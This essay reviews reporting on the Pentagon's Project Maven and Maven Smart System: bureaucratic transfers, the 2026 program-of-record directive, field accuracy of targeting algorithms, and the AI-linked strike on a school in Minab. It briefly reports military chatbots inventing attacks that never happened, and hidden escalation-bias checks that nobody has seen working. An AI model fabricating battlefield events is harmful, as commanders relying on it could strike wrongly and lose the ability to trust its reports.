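The change must have been fairly quick, at least in how Whitworth treated the project. By September 2022 Shanahan had heard that Whitworth had made Maven his priority, and said this was why he felt "more optimistic than ever" about the transfer. In May 2023 Whitworth praised Maven in a speech to the geospatial intelligence industry. DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate 'Maven' AI capabilities into workflows* (2023) quotes him as saying that NGA had improved the accuracy of target locations and "refined our test and evaluation process". He also told reporters that "all targeting is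 inherently geospatial", which was a good argument for putting NGA in charge.

Better testing would have resolved his original worry. But by then he was also responsible for the programme, and agency heads rarely criticise their own flagship projects in public. He said he was "dying to tell" reporters how the commands were using Maven, but couldn't because of secrecy.

NGA made its part of Maven a program of record, meaning a military programme with its own budget line, on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). Ten months later, in DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced a joint evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated its part of Maven. Maven Smart System, a separate product, did not get the same status.

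### The 2026 directive

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. In the same four-page memo, he ordered NGA to transfer the system's administration, oversight and support to the CDAO's program office, and said the Army's existing agreement with Palantir would cover all the contracts.

Michael took over NGA's power to approve the platform's security. The CDAO also reports to him, so the same part of the Pentagon is now responsible for spreading the system quickly and for deciding whether it is safe to run. This removes an obstacle that Cukor's team had complained about, but also an outside check. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left security flaws.

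The new status would put the platform in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Manson told the same outlet that the directive would "solidify the funding stream" for an expansion already under way, and that the second Trump administration wanted to go much faster.

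Emelia Probasco of CSET saw a risk in waiting to make Maven Smart System a program of record. She said the armed services do not properly organise training and maintenance until something has that status, so the system had gone without formal training. But she also thought it had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and that it would have grown more slowly if it had become a program of record earlier. Her view fits Manson's account of Cukor, though nobody can know how Maven would have done with more structure.

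Feinberg left the platform's permanent home undecided. He asked Michael to consider a new office for CJADC2, the effort to connect all the services' data, and that office might take over Maven Smart System. NGA's Maven was not supposed to change, but Manson said she would check.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed Michael to adjust the timetable if the transition threatened to disrupt the military's use of the system. In August a Pentagon official was still talking about evaluating "programmatic options". On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said of the change only that Feinberg had ordered it, and Vincent did the same in late November.

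*Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR)* (Prior, 2026), a short stock-market article from 8 October, states that the designation has happened. It gives no date or source, and may be repeating the news from March. The lack of an announcement does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, especially since the Pentagon says so little about Maven.

Meanwhile, the platform kept growing. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference that it had gone from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked Congress for over $1.5 billion to expand access in fiscal year 2027.

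The new director was Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer who had served in special operations units and commanded a military intelligence brigade. Her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, says her job was to work with the armed services to expand the platform. Anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that she was also leading work on the proposed command-and-control office.

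The colonel may have lasted less than four months, since Vincent's anonymous source reported in late November that she had left. Feinberg had written in March that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability", but the Pentagon would not name a successor.

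## Was military AI held back by bureaucracy or pushed too fast?

In one common story, the US military is racing to use AI before anyone has properly tested or debated it. In another, it is so slow to change that it will enter its next war with outdated tools. When Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, asked Manson in March 2026 which story fitted her reporting, she said "both can be true". In Bateman and Manson, she supports the second story with complaints from insiders. Service members were furious that they had to lock away their iPhones before work and then use far less sophisticated technology. Others said they had left the CIA because they could get better spying equipment from Amazon.

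The second Trump administration has promised to go faster, but Manson pointed out that it took a year to say so and that the subject has since become politicised. She thinks the politicisation probably slows the bureaucracy, because officials have to deal with it instead of testing and deploying AI. She said the public cannot judge whether the military is moving too fast without concrete examples showing where an algorithm was reliable, when commanders decided not to rely on one, and whether operators had enough time to question the result. Officials often say that a human will always make the decision, but she does not find this sufficient.

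Her own reporting includes many such examples, which suggest that the Pentagon was slow to gather data and connect its computers but quick to give soldiers weak algorithms. Most date from before the CDAO opened in 2022 or from its first year or so, so they are better evidence about the department than about the office.

### Bad software and slow adoption

American units in Afghanistan changed every six months and often failed to pass on what they had learned. In *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an interview with The Verge, Manson described a common idea that the US had essentially fought the same war forty times. Kraus notes that when Cukor helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan in 2011, it revealed that American forces had raided one location at least twenty times. Much of the information was in Excel and PowerPoint. An Army artillery officer told Manson, "We've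 killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine," a line Pollard quotes in *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, a review for The Cipher Brief.

When Maven started, analysts were sometimes getting through as little as 4% of the drone footage. Cukor said people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His figures are probably an impression rather than a measurement, but the GAO found similar problems years later. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the GAO reported in April 2025 that the services were duplicating each other's work on connecting their data, that data rules were restrictive, and that few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments.

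Cukor expected the change to take twenty years, and Manson reckons the military is about halfway through. Maven started quickly, though. The team had algorithms in Somalia by the end of 2017, about eight months after Robert Work approved the project, and The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026) calls Maven's early progress "warp speed" by the standards of defence ministries. Most of the delay came later, when the team tried to persuade large commands to adopt the software.

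### Would earlier AI have saved lives?

Some of Maven's supporters say delay killed people. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance and wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if AI had reached the military's drone feeds sooner.

The evidence for this is weak. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019, and another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020. Microsoft and Amazon took on more of the work. Maven was still in use during the withdrawal, when it estimated the size of the crowds at the Kabul airfield, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book. Google's departure therefore does not explain why the drone crew had no help from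 Maven. Maven's algorithms could detect people and vehicles but not identify the people. They might have alerted the crew to a bystander, but they could not have shown that the intended target was innocent.

Another team member told Manson about American troops firing on their own side in 2011. "An algorithm would never have taken that shot," he said fourteen years later, though nobody can check this. He also claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but many of the algorithms that Maven deployed in war were worse.

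There is better evidence that AI can sometimes help. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took about 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and the crew called off the strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Manson also told NPR, in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), that AI sometimes located Marines in a battle fast enough for commanders to confirm they were safe before calling in a missile.

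These cases make it plausible that earlier use would have saved somebody. They don't show how many lives it would have saved on balance, because people remember cases like the shepherd's more readily than false alarms. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained to Manson that supporters always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks it is easy to say how in individual cases, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

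### How the algorithms performed in the field

Before Maven, developers had trained some of the models on ordinary pictures, and these models could recognise bridal veils and the tiers of wedding cakes. In Somalia, the models labelled a cloud as a school bus. The labels also flickered, because the software assessed each still image in a video separately, so a label could appear, vanish and reappear within a second. Manson told Hendrix that operators found this very distracting, and that the software marked everything it could. The design of the label also mattered, because a solid blob might cover the weapon on a man's shoulder, while an outlined box left it visible.

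The operators disconnected the software, and after they began using it again, more than half of its detections were still wrong. The following year in Afghanistan, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

The AI improved in the desert, but the improvement did not carry over to a different environment. The Economist's review gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines was 30% "or lower".

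Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. The algorithms had trouble with snow and Russian tanks, and could not detect when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and called technology companies in the middle of the night to have the algorithms retrained. The scores began to recover. The team chose about two dozen algorithms for Ukraine from more than 1,500 developed in 2021 and 2022.

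Some of Maven Smart System's problems had nothing to do with AI. Manson told Fresh Air (2026), another NPR programme, that the system often lagged by eight seconds because data crossed the Atlantic up to four times. The book also reports, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, that locations could be wrong by up to 50 metres. A senior commander who used the system still gave it only a C-plus in 2023.

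The percentages are hard to interpret exactly. An algorithm can miss a real tank or report one that isn't there, and a single score may hide which mistake is more common. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was making ten false detections per square kilometre, so a search of 1,000 square kilometres would leave people with 10,000 to reject. Maven's team also struggled to compare the software with people because it had no baseline for human accuracy. In one set of tests, the software identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

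Most of these results are from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since then. CSIS believes Maven Smart System has improved too, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

Both bureaucracy and bad technology hampered the drone boats meant for a war over Taiwan. To train algorithms to recognise Chinese ships, Maven needed pictures from the Navy, whose submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy resisted before it agreed to help. By 2025 the team could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a video in which an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer. But the algorithms for the drones arrived late, officials fought over the work, and some manufacturers preferred their own software, although Manson understands that Maven had more data. Even a well-run office would have had trouble with the boats, because on those with only one camera, a splash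 of seawater could make the software lose its target.

### What became faster

An NGA official told Manson that capacity rose from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. That official is still the only source for these figures, since CSIS repeats the increase from 1,000 to 5,000 but takes it from her book.

In Iran the military came nowhere near 5,000 a day. After a thousand on the first day, the total passed 9,000 in just under four weeks, by Manson's count on Fresh Air, an average of roughly 350 a day. The Spectator's reviewer thinks the opening burst owed more to earlier planning than to AI, and that the later pace was about the same as in Iraq in 2003. He suggests that supplies and tired crews still limit a war more than computing does.

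Much of the time saved was in getting permission to strike, a process that used to involve telephone calls and moving information between separate screens. Large language models helped with getting permission and matching weapons to targets, while computer vision searched for the targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

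Manson also found a change in who does the work. The corps had people at six points in its process:

1. assessing the approach to an operation
2. assessing the data
3. deciding to act
4. communicating the decision
5. firing
6. reporting what happened

With Maven, computers replaced people at three of the six steps, and a person only supervised a fourth. People still made the decision to act and carried it out. Manson's reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024 and describes one corps, so it may not apply everywhere.

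A count of targets or decision points doesn't measure accuracy, because a school and a missile launcher each count as one target. CSIS argues that Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence, some of it from Palantir's own documents, is about how the software works. It cites no test of whether the faster decisions were as good.

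Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the pace of AI warfare was eroding the military's ability to cross-check targets. One officer described to her how he agreed with the algorithm's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Pollard thinks Manson overstates how new AI warfare is, since armies have always used technology to kill more efficiently, but he also worries that people may end up merely approving a machine's work at industrial speed.

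Chatbots add a further risk. Manson has met military users frustrated that chatbots sometimes invented attacks that had never happened. NGA officials told her that hidden checks look for problems such as a bias towards escalation before a commander sees an answer, but she has not seen these checks working.

### Which delays protect people

Some delays only waste time, but others give people a chance to catch a mistake. Wiping the hard drives on Navy planes and sending data across the Atlantic four times didn't make anyone safer. Stopping a test was worthwhile, however, after an autonomous boat accidentally switched on while under tow, capsized the boat pulling it and headed for the captain in the water. The testers wrote new safety procedures.

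The old telephone calls are harder to judge because they were slow but gave people a chance to object. Manson often thinks of the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The embassy had moved, and the map used for the strike was out of date. Someone who was worried tried to call but couldn't reach the right person in time. A connected system could have made it much faster both to pass on that doubt and to send the wrong target to a weapon.

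On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that it had been separated from the compound by 2016, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it as military. In a Guardian essay, the technology historian Kevin Baker blamed the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal".

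In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. Officials involved in the review blamed old intelligence and satellite pictures, too much reliance on AI, and staffing cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians, according to a newsletter's account of the story, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The review was still unpublished in late October, and the exact role of AI was unresolved.

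If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon was both too slow and too fast, because it took at least ten years to correct a record and cut the staff who might have noticed the error while relying more on software that used its data. Manson said in March that no AI could overcome a wrong database if the military set it up to trust that database, but that AI might help by checking the record against a source as ordinary as Google Maps. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

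### Does AI have to learn in war?

Cukor accepted that the early algorithms were poor. He wanted them on the battlefield anyway, because he thought using them there was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers to use and trust them. In the book excerpt, Manson calls his push to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars" one of his most controversial decisions.

His best evidence is Ukraine, where nobody had properly trained the algorithms for snow or for the tanks there, and they improved once the Americans had pictures of both. The operators in Somalia also taught the team things it probably would not have learned in a laboratory, such as how irritating a flickering label is.

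One objection is that soldiers and civilians bear the risk while the software improves. Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001 that did not involve AI. American troops were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. She said the military too often discovers such worst cases in the field.

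Cukor's argument also has a technical weakness. If an algorithm can learn to work in the Afghan desert and then fail in the Philippines, its success in one war is weak evidence that it will work in the next. An army that relies on wartime learning may have its worst software in the opening days of a war, when Manson thinks it matters most.

Maven's history offers safer ways to learn. At first the team ran its algorithms alongside live operations but not as part of them, so mistakes mainly just angered analysts. For the Pacific, the team began collecting pictures of Chinese ships in 2023, in peacetime. Neither method can reproduce everything that happens in a war, but both show that "the only way" to learn is too strong a claim.

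Supporters of AI told Manson that how much risk is acceptable depends on where AI is used. At sea, a missile that misses will probably hit water, while in a city it may hit civilians. The distinction is reasonable if civilian ships have had time to leave and the algorithms can recognise America's own vessels.

### Mavericks and bureaucrats

Pollard admires the book but thinks it sometimes relies too obviously on a familiar plot in which grit wins in the end, with "visionary operators in the field, calcified troglodytes in headquarters". Other readers have found the same plot. The Spectator's reviewer writes of vested interests that obstruct the team "at every turn", and Ethics Unwrapped treats the book largely as a study of a bureaucracy resisting change. Some of this was probably unavoidable because Manson built the story around Cukor.

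But much of her evidence doesn't fit her narrative. In Somalia, people in the field rightly rejected the software, while its enthusiasts were at headquarters. The deputy secretary of defense supported Maven from the start, and it took over funding from an existing satellite imagery project. CSET likewise describes Maven Smart System as the work of Army users and technology companies, "enabled by DOD leadership and policies".

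Manson's portrait of Cukor is mixed. She reports that the Marine Corps reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture at Maven, and that he came to worry about the "dark parts" of the technology he had promoted.
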